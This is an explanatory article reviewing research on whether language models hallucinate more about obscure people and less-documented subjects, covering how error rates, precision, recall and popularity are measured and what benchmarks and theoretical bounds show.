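# Do AI Models Make More Factual Errors About Obscure People and Minority Subjects?

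## What uneven error means and how it is measured

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. Many people look things up with chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and some of the answers are false. A model may give a head of state's birthday correctly but make one up for a minor novelist. Uneven error is this kind of difference in accuracy between types of subject.

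It is fairly well established that models know less about subjects that people have written little about. Whether they also make more false statements about those subjects is harder to settle, partly because researchers use the term "hallucination rate" for at least three different calculations.

### How facts get into a model

A language model learns facts as it is trained to predict text. Developers train it on trillions of words of web pages, books and other text, and after each batch they adjust its internal numbers so that the words that actually came next become a little more probable. What the model can then state from training alone, without looking anything up, is called its parametric knowledge. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked this process for single facts by inserting new ones into the training text of an open model, OLMo-7B,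 and checking after every step how probable the right answer had become. The probability jumped as soon as the model was trained on a fact, then fell until the fact appeared again. These results suggest that a model retains a fact when it appears often enough in training to offset the forgetting in between.

Training text mentions some entities (particular things a question can be about, such as people, places, companies or events) far more often than others. In the training text of the OLMo-2 models, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. Most entities are mentioned far less often than Luxembourg, which is a sovereign state. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sorted the films on the database IMDb by how many votes users had cast on them.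 The top 767 films held a third of all the votes, the next 4,113 held another third, and the remaining 7.5 million, known as the long tail, shared the rest.

People write mostly about the present and about subjects that others already discuss, in the languages that dominate the web. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) therefore classifies rare knowledge by language, culture, specialist field and time, and notes that researchers have no agreed definition of the long tail.

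How often something appears in the training text seems to drive what a model learns about it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training existing models on new documents and found that they learned little or nothing about rare entities. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, across languages, models were more likely to recall facts that appeared frequently in the training text. Those findings are correlations, but Chan and colleagues intervened on frequency by training small models on text in which every country appeared about equally often. Small models trained on ordinary text go through an early phase of answering "which country is larger?" with whichever country has appeared more often in their training text. This habit was much weaker in the models trained on the evened-out text.

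### Wrong answers and missing answers

A hallucination, or confabulation, is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a dictionary definition that adds that the statement is plausible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that three popular models each gave a wrong title when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates such errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from errors of faithfulness, where a model misreports a document that the user has given it. The errors at issue for obscure people are errors about the world.

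A model can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions. Each response is compared with a reference answer, called the ground truth, and graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A response that names both men and admits uncertainty still counts as incorrect.

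There are several ways to turn the three grades into an error rate. Here, c is the number of correct answers, w is the number of wrong answers and a is the number of abstentions.

- **Errors per question** are w / (c + w + a), the wrong answers divided by everything asked. Sun and colleagues call this the hallucination rate.
- **Errors per attempt** are w / (c + w), which leaves the abstentions out. *FactNet* (2026) calls this the hallucination rate.
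- **Errors per miss** are w / (w + a), the wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. This is the hallucination rate of AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge in fields such as law, health and software that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced. They also put partly correct answers in the denominator.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about famous people and gets 90 right, gets 8 wrong, and declines 2. On 100 questions about obscure people, it gets 30 right, gets 20 wrong, and declines 50.

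| | Famous people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per question | 8 / 100 = 8% | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Errors per attempt | 8 / 98 = 8% | 20 / 50 = 40% |
| Errors per miss | 8 / 10 = 80% | 20 / 70 = 29% |

The model makes two and a half times as many errors per question about obscure people as about famous people, and about five times as many per attempt. Its rate of errors per miss, however, is far higher for famous people. All the rows describe the same model. Errors per miss excludes the 90 correct answers about famous people and is calculated only from the ten failures, most of which were wrong answers because the model hardly ever declined.

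The rate of errors per miss is useful for comparing models on the same questions. Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of their questions correctly, but of the questions they missed, Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% and GPT-5 to 81%. The rate is a bad measure for comparing subjects because it can rise when a model improves. If the model in the example learned the answers to 40 of the 50 questions about obscure people that it had declined, its errors per miss would rise from 29% to 67% with no additional false statements. The benchmark's headline score, correct answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, does not have this problem. In the original example, it is 82 for the famous people and 10 for the obscure ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' current version of the benchmark, defines errors per miss the same way, and the lowest rate on it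 is now 4%.

The disagreement also turns up in real results. Sun and colleagues published the shares of right and wrong answers for popular ("head") and unpopular ("tail") entities, and the other two rates follow by division:

| | GPT-4, head | GPT-4, tail | Llama 2 (70B), head | Llama 2 (70B), tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40.3% | 19.0% | 16.2% | 6.1% |
| Declined | 36.4% | 65.1% | 53.5% | 55.3% |
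| Errors per question | 23% | 16% | 30% | 39% |
| Errors per attempt | 37% | 46% | 65% | 86% |
| Errors per miss | 39% | 20% | 36% | 41% |

Both models knew much less about the tail, but GPT-4 produced fewer falsehoods per question there than on the head, while Llama 2 produced more. The difference is in the row for declining. GPT-4 abstained nearly twice as often on the tail as on the head, while Llama 2 abstained at about the same rate on both. The exact figures for these 2023 models matter less now than the pattern. A model that knows less about a subject says more false things about it only if it doesn't abstain often enough to compensate.

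Abstention varies a lot between models that know the same amount. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave responses that matched the description of the entity 38.8% of the time, yet Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma on 59%. Abstention also varies with the instructions. Sun and colleagues told models to answer "unsure" when not confident, which significantly reduced hallucination. Ordinary users rarely add such an instruction, so a test that includes it may understate how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

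Errors per question and errors per attempt are useful to different people. Errors per question, multiplied by the number of questions, give the number of falsehoods in circulation about someone, which matters to that person. A reader who already has an answer can use errors per attempt to judge how far to trust it, because that measure excludes abstentions, which the reader never sees.

### Precision and recall

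An open-ended request such as "tell me about this person" produces a paragraph that can mix true and false statements, so researchers split it into individual statements and score each one. Precision is the share of the model's statements about an entity that the evidence supports. Recall is the share of the known facts about the entity that the model states. If a reference lists 30 facts about a person, and a model's biography makes four statements, three of which match facts on the list, the biography has a precision of 75% and a recall of 10%.

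*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the standard way to measure precision, the share of a model's statements that a source supports. The researchers asked models for biographies, had annotators split each one into short statements containing a single piece of information, and checked these against Wikipedia. ChatGPT at that time averaged 35 statements per biography and a precision of 58%. The score leaves out cases where a model declines to answer and, as the researchers acknowledge, a model can score higher by saying little.

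An unsupported statement is not necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements that annotators had marked as unsupported. In seven, the conflict emerged only from reading the whole Wikipedia page, often because the page didn't mention something it would have mentioned if true. Another three were annotators' mistakes. A true statement about someone with a three-line article has fewer places to find support, which should lower measured precision for obscure people even where the model is right. For people with common names, measured precision can instead be too high. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about Dick Hanley that combines facts about different people with that name. It scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every statement, even though the person it describes does not exist.

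*LongRecall* (2025) defines recall as the share of reference facts covered by the generated statements, either singly or in combination. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement of precision and recall. Giordano and Razniewski asked 20 models for everything they knew about entities from Wikipedia, then checked the output against the article and up to 20 web documents. Precision reached 93% for GPT-5 Nano, which stated very little, and no model exceeded 35% recall. All three models tested by type of subject did worst on people. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, and had a precision of 82% and a recall of 13.5%. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes it say less about people. If so, its low recall is partly a result of that training and a poor measure of what the model has stored. The recall figures also depend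 on the reference, since 20 web documents held only 41% of the information that 200 did.

GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% for the least popular group of entities to 39% for the most popular, while its precision rose only from 76% to 79%. By these measures, the model left out more about obscure subjects, but what it included was about as reliable.

Neither measure treats an invented criminal conviction as worse than a wrong birth year. Min and colleagues give every statement equal weight. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights facts by importance, but does so when measuring recall, to catch serious omissions.

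### Measuring who is obscure

Popularity means how much people write or read about an entity. The relevant measure for a model is how often the entity appeared in its training text, but most companies keep that text private, and counting names across billions of words takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) gave those reasons for using monthly Wikipedia page views instead. Other researchers count an entity's statements in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. For some subjects, Sun and colleagues counted recorded facts or authored works.

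These stand-ins agree only modestly with one another. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views, mentions in Wikipedia articles and the number of recorded facts pointing to an entity, and found correlations of 0.26 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared page views with mentions in a model's training data, which they could count because the OLMo models have a public training corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.76 for 2,000 entities. However, the sample included only the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, and almost any two measures of fame will agree when the middle is left out. Among the least-mentioned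 entities alone, the correlation was 0.10, and for people it was 0.003. Some of that drop is expected when looking at a narrower range, but the most-mentioned entities also cover a narrower range, and their correlation was 0.41.

Page views can therefore separate film stars from forgotten actors but are nearly useless for ranking the forgotten actors. This is a problem for any study of minorities, because fame varies within every ethnic group and a researcher testing whether identity affects error has to compare people of equal popularity. If the measure of popularity is unreliable for obscure people, the comparison is too. Nearly all of these measures also cover only people who have a Wikipedia article, which most people do not.

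### Error and harm

The error rate is also only one factor in harm. The expected harm a model does to a person is roughly the number of times people ask about them, multiplied by the errors per question, the damage an average falsehood does, and the chance that nobody corrects it.

If users asked about a prime minister a million times and about a local teacher 50 times, the error rates in the worked example would produce 80,000 false statements about the prime minister and 10 about the teacher. Most of the 80,000 would be wrong dates and misattributed quotations, which anyone could correct from a newspaper archive, and the prime minister has a press office to respond to them. But if one of the 10 statements about the teacher is a made-up arrest and the person asking is a prospective employer, there may be no other page about the teacher to check it against. The teacher has the higher error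 rate and the prime minister has more false statements, but either could suffer the greater harm.

Wei and colleagues suggest a scoring rule that partly connects error to harm. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer minus p, with p set according to how bad a mistake would be. With p at 9, the model in the worked example scores +18 on its hundred questions about famous people and −150 on the obscure ones, so somebody who cared that much about mistakes should not ask it about obscure people at all. But a single p treats all falsehoods as equally bad, and it measures the harm to the person asking rather than to the person described, who had no say in the question. Abstention can also harm the person described through erasure, which means being left out of an account where one belongs, or replaced in it by someone better known.

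Arguments about obscure and minority subjects tend to conflate three claims. The first is that models know less about these subjects, which is measured by recall and the share of questions answered correctly. The second is that models say more false things about them, which is measured by precision, errors per question and errors per attempt. The third is that these falsehoods do more damage, which requires different evidence: what the model said about whom, who read it, what they did next, and whether anyone corrected it.

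## Famous and obscure subjects: how accuracy changes with fame

Researchers test the effect of fame by sorting subjects by popularity and asking a model the same kinds of questions about each group. In nearly all of these experiments, models give fewer correct answers about the obscure groups. The findings on false statements are more mixed, largely because models differ in how often they decline to answer.

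### Accuracy and the number of documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied models whose training text is public. For each of many trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, the largest open model in the study, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

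The count is rough. The researchers read one "relevant" document for each of 300 questions, and only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question. But counting pairs predicted accuracy better than counting mentions of the subject alone. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, mentions of the subject no longer predicted accuracy. For a question about a politician's birthplace, what matters is how many pages give the birthplace, which may be only two even if thousands name the politician.

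Two comparisons suggest that questions about rare subjects are not inherently harder. People given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, and so did GPT-Neo models given the paragraph containing the answer. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but only a little on those with few, which the model had already answered poorly.

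At least one survey misreports these results. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, credit Kandpal and colleagues with finding that GPT-4's precision falls below 40% for people with fewer than ten Wikipedia page views a day, against more than 90% for very popular people. The original paper tested GPT-Neo, BLOOM and GPT-3 models, and it first appeared four months before OpenAI released GPT-4. It also sorted questions by document count rather than people by page views. The survey's own chart contradicts its text, putting the drop below 40% at fewer than 100 views a day.

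*When Not to Trust Language Models* reached a similar conclusion about popularity without using the training text. It introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and sorted them by the subject's page views. The strongest GPT-3 model answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects. The correlation between popularity and accuracy was stronger for larger models. It was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model, which answered few questions correctly even about popular subjects.

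Unlike with other questions, models did well at every level of popularity when asked which country a subject belonged to, probably because they could often guess from the name. A correct nationality for an obscure person may therefore be a guess from a surname, and such guesses go wrong when the name suggests another country. Two of the errors that Giordano and Razniewski list look like this: a model called Marie-Françoise Plissart French when she is Belgian, and Whitmell P. Martin British when he was American.

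The two 2022 papers differed on how much larger models would help. In PopQA, accuracy on the least popular subjects rose only from 15% for a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters to 19% for GPT-3. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare questions improved steadily with model size, but so slowly that matching human accuracy would take a BLOOM model with more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, a million times as many as a trillion-parameter model has. Both results suggested that increasing size alone was a poor way to improve accuracy on obscure subjects.

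### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Newer models suggest that forecast was too pessimistic about what a model can store. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages of varying popularity. They first gave a model the text of an article up to the point where a fact appears, and checked whether it could supply the fact, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed there. If it could, they counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored somewhere in the model. They then asked four questions about the same fact without the article, two in each direction with different wordings. For example, Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, so one question asks where Oasis played its first gig and the reverse asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A fact counted as known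 only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without "thinking" (generating intermediate reasoning before answering), they failed to recall 25–33% of them. The gap between popular and rare facts was only a few percentage points for encoding but often more than 25% for recall. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions.

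A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds on one of two tasks, but it must succeed on four out of four to count as knowing the fact. That difference would produce some gap between encoding and knowledge for any fact, but it doesn't explain why the gap is so much wider for rare facts. The main result therefore stands. Current models often contain a rare fact but fail to produce it when asked an ordinary question.

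If a model has stored a fact about a person but can't recall it, that person is no better off than if the model had never learned it. Calderon and colleagues told the models to reply with only the answer, and fewer than 5% of responses were partly correct, unattempted or impossible to grade. Nearly every failure of recall therefore produced a false answer.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

Neither Kandpal and colleagues nor the PopQA experiments separated wrong answers from abstentions, so their results show only that models know less about obscure subjects. Head-to-Tail, Sun and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, did separate them. Its 18,171 questions cover films, books, academic research and general topics, with equal numbers for the head, middle and tail of each popularity ranking. Towards the tail, GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers per question and Llama 2 gave more, although both models knew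 less about these obscure subjects.

The questions about films show most clearly that abstention accounts for the difference:

| Film questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, famous | 59.3% | 14.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4, obscure | 10.9% | 14.7% | 74.4% |
| Llama 2 (70B), famous | 39.2% | 28.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 2 (70B), obscure | 10.7% | 44.9% | 44.4% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 correctly answered almost the same share of questions about obscure films. Llama 2 gave three times as many wrong answers, though, because it attempted more than half of the questions while GPT-4 attempted a quarter. The share of all questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly didn't change with fame. But among the questions it attempted, its error rate rose from 20% for famous films to 57% for obscure ones, so its answers about obscure films were much less reliable.

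Across all topics, GPT-4 declined to answer 65% of the tail questions and 36% of the head questions, and it answered 16% of the tail questions wrong. If it had declined only 36% of the tail questions, it would have answered at least 29% of them wrong, assuming the extra guesses were no more accurate than the ones it made, and 45% if the extra guesses were all wrong.

Sun and colleagues suspect that some models decline more questions than others because of the training that follows learning from raw text, including reinforcement learning. An older model, LLaMA-33B, declined fewer than 2% of the questions and answered 80% wrongly. GPT-4 also declined to answer questions about obscure subjects partly because the prompt invited models to answer "unsure".

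The wrong answers were usually plausible. GPT-4 answered "actor" when asked for the profession of TJ Singh, known for the 2012 film *John Carter*, but Singh worked in visual effects. Fame didn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-4 got only 46% right even on the most popular tenth of the head questions.

### Longer answers about rivers, disasters and cars

Models can easily decline a short question, but they usually answer a request for a description with several paragraphs. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the accuracy of such descriptions depends on the subject's fame. Its dataset, RiDiC, contains 1,000 each of rivers, natural disasters and car models. The researchers divided each type into three tiers by English Wikipedia page views in 2024, so that each tier of the full ranking accounted for a third of all views. Among rivers, the Yangtze is in the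 top tier and England's River Yare is in the bottom one. Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5 wrote about each entity in English and, where a Chinese Wikipedia page existed, in Chinese. An automated checker based on FActScore then measured the texts' precision against Wikipedia.

The table gives precision for the most popular tier, followed by the least popular.

| | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
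| Llama, English | 58% → 25% | 72% → 43% | 53% → 32% |
| Qwen, English | 61% → 27% | 74% → 42% | 58% → 35% |
| GPT-5, English | 74% → 50% | 88% → 63% | 77% → 63% |
| Llama, Chinese | 39% → 15% | 48% → 27% | 33% → 18% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 43% → 18% | 45% → 27% | 40% → 23% |
| GPT-5, Chinese | 50% → 35% | 45% → 39% | 45% → 40% |

In every row, precision fell as the subjects became more obscure. The models also wrote nearly as much about obscure entities as about famous ones. GPT-5 averaged 30 statements about a famous river, about 8 of them unsupported, and 27 about an obscure one, about 14 of them unsupported. For disasters, the number of unsupported statements per answer rose from about 3 to about 9. GPT-5 therefore made more unsupported statements about obscure subjects in these longer answers, unlike GPT-4 in the short-question test.

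Some of the drop comes from the checking, because obscure entities have shorter articles to check against. When Braslavski and colleagues added pages from a Wikipedia search to the evidence, Llama's precision on obscure rivers rose from 25% to 29%, and its gap between famous and obscure rivers shrank from 33 points to 26. GPT-5's gap shrank by nearly half for all three types of entity; for rivers, it fell from 24 points to 13. But much of that change came from lower scores for famous entities. The checker uses only the five highest-ranked passages, and the added pages may have displaced better ones. The size of GPT-5's true gap is therefore uncertain, but a gap remained under both methods.

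A separate check avoided the problem by comparing the river lengths in the answers with those in Wikidata. GPT-5's typical error (the root mean square) was 51 km for famous rivers and 99 km for obscure ones, and Llama's was 84 km and 223 km. Obscure rivers are shorter on average, so an error of the same size is a larger share of their length. Lengths could be checked for 420 obscure rivers in GPT-5's answers and about 500 in each smaller model's, which suggests that GPT-5 left the length out more often.

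The Chinese scores are lower throughout, partly because of the checker again. It scored Chinese translations of human-judged statements at an average precision of 54%, while humans had scored the originals at 62%. Scores fall with obscurity about as steeply in Chinese as in English for the two small models, but much less steeply for GPT-5. (The paper's text and results table give different figures for Llama on obscure entities in Chinese, and the figures used here are from the table.) The shallower decline is hard to interpret because the tiers are based on English page views. For disasters, English and Chinese page views have a correlation of only 0.16, so a disaster in the bottom tier may be well known to Chinese readers.

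### Precision and recall in newer models

Giordano and Razniewski found a different pattern for a newer OpenAI model using BeQu, the benchmark they introduced in *Beyond Questions*. To test the effect of popularity, they grouped entities by their number of Wikidata statements: fewer than 20 (62% of the entities), 20 to 49 (33%), and 50 or more (5%). They prompted three models for as much information as possible about 200 entities from each group.

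| | | Low popularity | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| | Recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| | Recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| | Recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

Each precision figure comes from a sample of 1,000 statements, with a margin of error of roughly three points either way. GPT-5.4's small rise in precision could therefore be due to chance, but its rise in recall could not. DeepSeek V3.2 was more complete and more accurate on the most popular subjects than on the least popular. Its recall on the least popular subjects was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's, but almost half of what it stated about them lacked support. Llama 4 Scout stated so little about any subject that popularity could not make a difference.

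GPT-5 was much less precise about obscure subjects than about famous ones in RiDiC, but GPT-5.4 was hardly less precise in BeQu. The models differ, but the instructions probably explain much of the contrast. Giordano and Razniewski told the model that there might be only five or ten facts for a less popular subject, and to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. These instructions encouraged the model to say less about obscure subjects, which ordinary requests for a description rarely do.

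Other experiments on BeQu support this explanation. The original prompt suggested 5–10 facts for popular subjects and one for others. When the researchers raised these numbers to 100–200 and 10–20, DeepSeek's precision fell from 69% to 49% and GPT-5.4's from 78% to 72%. Raising Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning it does before answering, had a similar effect. The model returned nothing for 90 of 500 entities at low effort and for 15 at high effort. Recall rose from 17% to 31%, and precision fell from 85% to 77%. Because the model also stated about twice as many facts, the number of unsupported statements per entity more than tripled, from about 1.6 to 5.4.

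Newer models have also improved mainly by making more statements. Giordano and Razniewski ran nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on the same 200 entities. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose from 0.135 to 0.443, while precision stayed between 75% and 88%. The rise was uneven. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of the nine but a recall of only 13.5%, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 then had somewhat lower precision but much higher recall. A newer model can score better on the benchmark and still produce more falsehoods about a particular subject, because a model that makes twice as many statements at the same precision also makes twice as many false ones.

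A model's answer can be entirely wrong. In a preliminary run, GPT-5.4 said that the architect Bruce Goff designed the Donald L. Conner House and that the house was in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference contradicted both claims.

All three models did worst on people. GPT-5.4's precision stayed fairly high because it gave many empty answers, but DeepSeek's precision, the share of its statements that the evidence supported, was only 35% on people, compared with 66% on events. The evidence contradicted 15% of DeepSeek's statements about people and neither supported nor contradicted the other 50%. Some of that 50% may be true but missing from the reference documents, and a reader checking an answer against the same documents could not tell which.

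### Weak and null results

Some studies find little or no effect of frequency. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on labelling phrases in hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. When the researchers marked the phrases for the models, between 14% and 19% of the codes they gave did not exist in the current US edition. The models made more of these errors on rarer concepts, but the correlation was only −0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. It was statistically significant because the sample was large. The frequency of the phrase itself had no detectable effect.

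This result is weaker evidence against an effect of fame than it looks. Born and colleagues counted how often each concept appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries, but a model learns a code from text that gives the concept and the code together. MCV and RDW, two routine blood test measurements, were among the phrases that most often led to invented codes. Doctors write them constantly but have little reason to write the code next to them. Kandpal and colleagues' distinction between mentions of a subject and mentions of the subject with the answer would predict this failure. Born and colleagues also don't count a real code for the wrong concept as a hallucination, although that error is more like a wrong birthplace than an invented code is.

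The correlation with a concept's specificity was slightly larger, at 0.09. Born and colleagues think this is because general codes appear more often in training text. They work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival coding system. That is a reason for caution about their comparison of products, but it matters less for the correlations.

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied facts that Llama 2 7B got right with one wording of the prompt and wrong with another. They sorted about 200 of the failures into wrong entities, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant replies, and found no significant relationship between the type of failure and the subject's page views. Wrong entities made up 28 of the 51 failures for the least popular subjects and 28 of 51 for the most popular.

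Those figures describe the kinds of failure that occur. They can't show whether failures are more common for obscure subjects, because the sample has about the same number of failures from each level of popularity. A separate analysis in the same paper measured how often failures occurred and found a weak tendency toward more of them for less popular subjects. The study also left out every fact the model never got right, and Kandpal and colleagues would expect most of the effect to be among those facts. Calderon and colleagues' far larger experiment also tested facts that models had stored, and found a substantial gap in recall between popular and rare ones.

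### Subjects with little or no documentation

The "obscure" subjects in these experiments are still fairly well documented. BeQu includes only entities with a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata, so the low-popularity group consists of entities with 10 to 19 statements. Giordano and Razniewski also used a language model to screen out entities with uninformative subjects or ambiguous names. The average entity in the full set had 15 web documents in addition to its article. A private person typically has no Wikipedia article or Wikidata entry, but may appear on a staff page or in a local news story, and may share a name with other people.

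RiDiC also leaves out the most obscure subjects. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, of which 40,914 have an English Wikipedia page. After Braslavski and colleagues removed the pages that Wikipedia's editors had labelled as stubs, 17,783 rivers remained, or 4% of the original list. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents because they thought a count of zero was probably a software error. Researchers need a reference to score answers against, so the first people and places they exclude are those with the least written about them.

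Extending the results below that floor is risky. Accuracy would probably continue to fall, but a model might also decline to answer more often when a name is unfamiliar. The closest available test uses invented subjects, which are absent from the training text just as a person whom no document mentions would be. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 such entities, some plausible (the Valdora Strait) and some absurd (the National Archive of Future Events). They used the same prompt, which told the model to return an empty list for unknown subjects, so the correct response was always an empty list.

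| | Invented entities described | Facts stated | Facts per described entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 | 7 |

Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to describe something that doesn't exist, but DeepSeek produced the most false statements because its answers were so long. Even GPT-5.4, whose precision barely changed across the popularity groups, made things up for more than a fifth of the names.

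*PhantomBench* (2026) tested other models on invented concepts. The models hallucinated more often when asked what a concept meant (33% of the time) than when asked whether it existed (16%). A user who asks "who is" a private person is also asking the kind of question that assumes there is something to tell.

The rates in *PhantomBench* ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3. But the models that most often declined to answer about invented concepts also tended to decline more often about real ones. Part of a low rate like Llama's may therefore come from a general tendency to decline, which also reduces the number of correct answers it gives about real subjects.

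## Why a model invents facts about a name it barely knows

Early training teaches a model to produce a plausible continuation for any text, including text about people it has no information on. Later training teaches it to decline some questions. But whether it declines seems to depend on how familiar the name is, and a model can recognize a name without having the fact the user wants.

### Facts that appear only once

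Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from similar facts. If a stranger's birthday wasn't in its training text, the model has to guess. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a model that predicts text well must get a certain share of such facts wrong, even if every sentence in its training text is true.

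The proof starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that a fifth of the birthday statements in a large collection of text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. In more text of the same sort, about a fifth of the birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays were missing from the collection. A good predictor therefore gives about a fifth of its probability to birthdays missing from the collection. But it has no information about which date belongs to which of these people. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so when the model generates text, nearly all of that fifth will be false.

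*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Its central quantity is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training text. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

Here, s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and d is the model's miscalibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time.

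Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people whose birthday appears once. Then s is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can keep its errors down to about 20%, which is close to that minimum. With only a million statements and the same s, the third term grows to 0.12 and the minimum drops to about 8%. The usual summary, that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% errors, is an approximation for very large collections.

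The theorem's unavoidable errors are about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. People whose birthdays appeared once are used only to estimate how often those unseen people come up, and a model with a perfect memory would get all of the once-mentioned birthdays right. In practice, models probably often get those wrong too, but for a different reason, which is that they tend to forget facts that appear only once.

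### What the bound leaves out

A model can avoid errors about rare facts by declining to answer. One that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would a program that looked up a fixed list of questions and declined everything else. Both would be badly calibrated as predictors of text, which makes d large and the floor meaningless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore says that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had only the first stage of training. That stage pushes d towards zero, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could predict better by rescaling those probabilities. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, has other goals. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

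The bound also sets no minimum for facts that appear more than once. Most academic papers appear repeatedly, on CVs, in indexes and in other papers' references, so *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* finds no statistical reason for models to invent their titles. Models do invent them, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The theorem likewise gives no reason why a model must be wrong about someone with a dozen web pages.

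The bound also assumes that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually implies nothing. The assumption suits birthdays better than nationalities, which a model can often guess from a surname.

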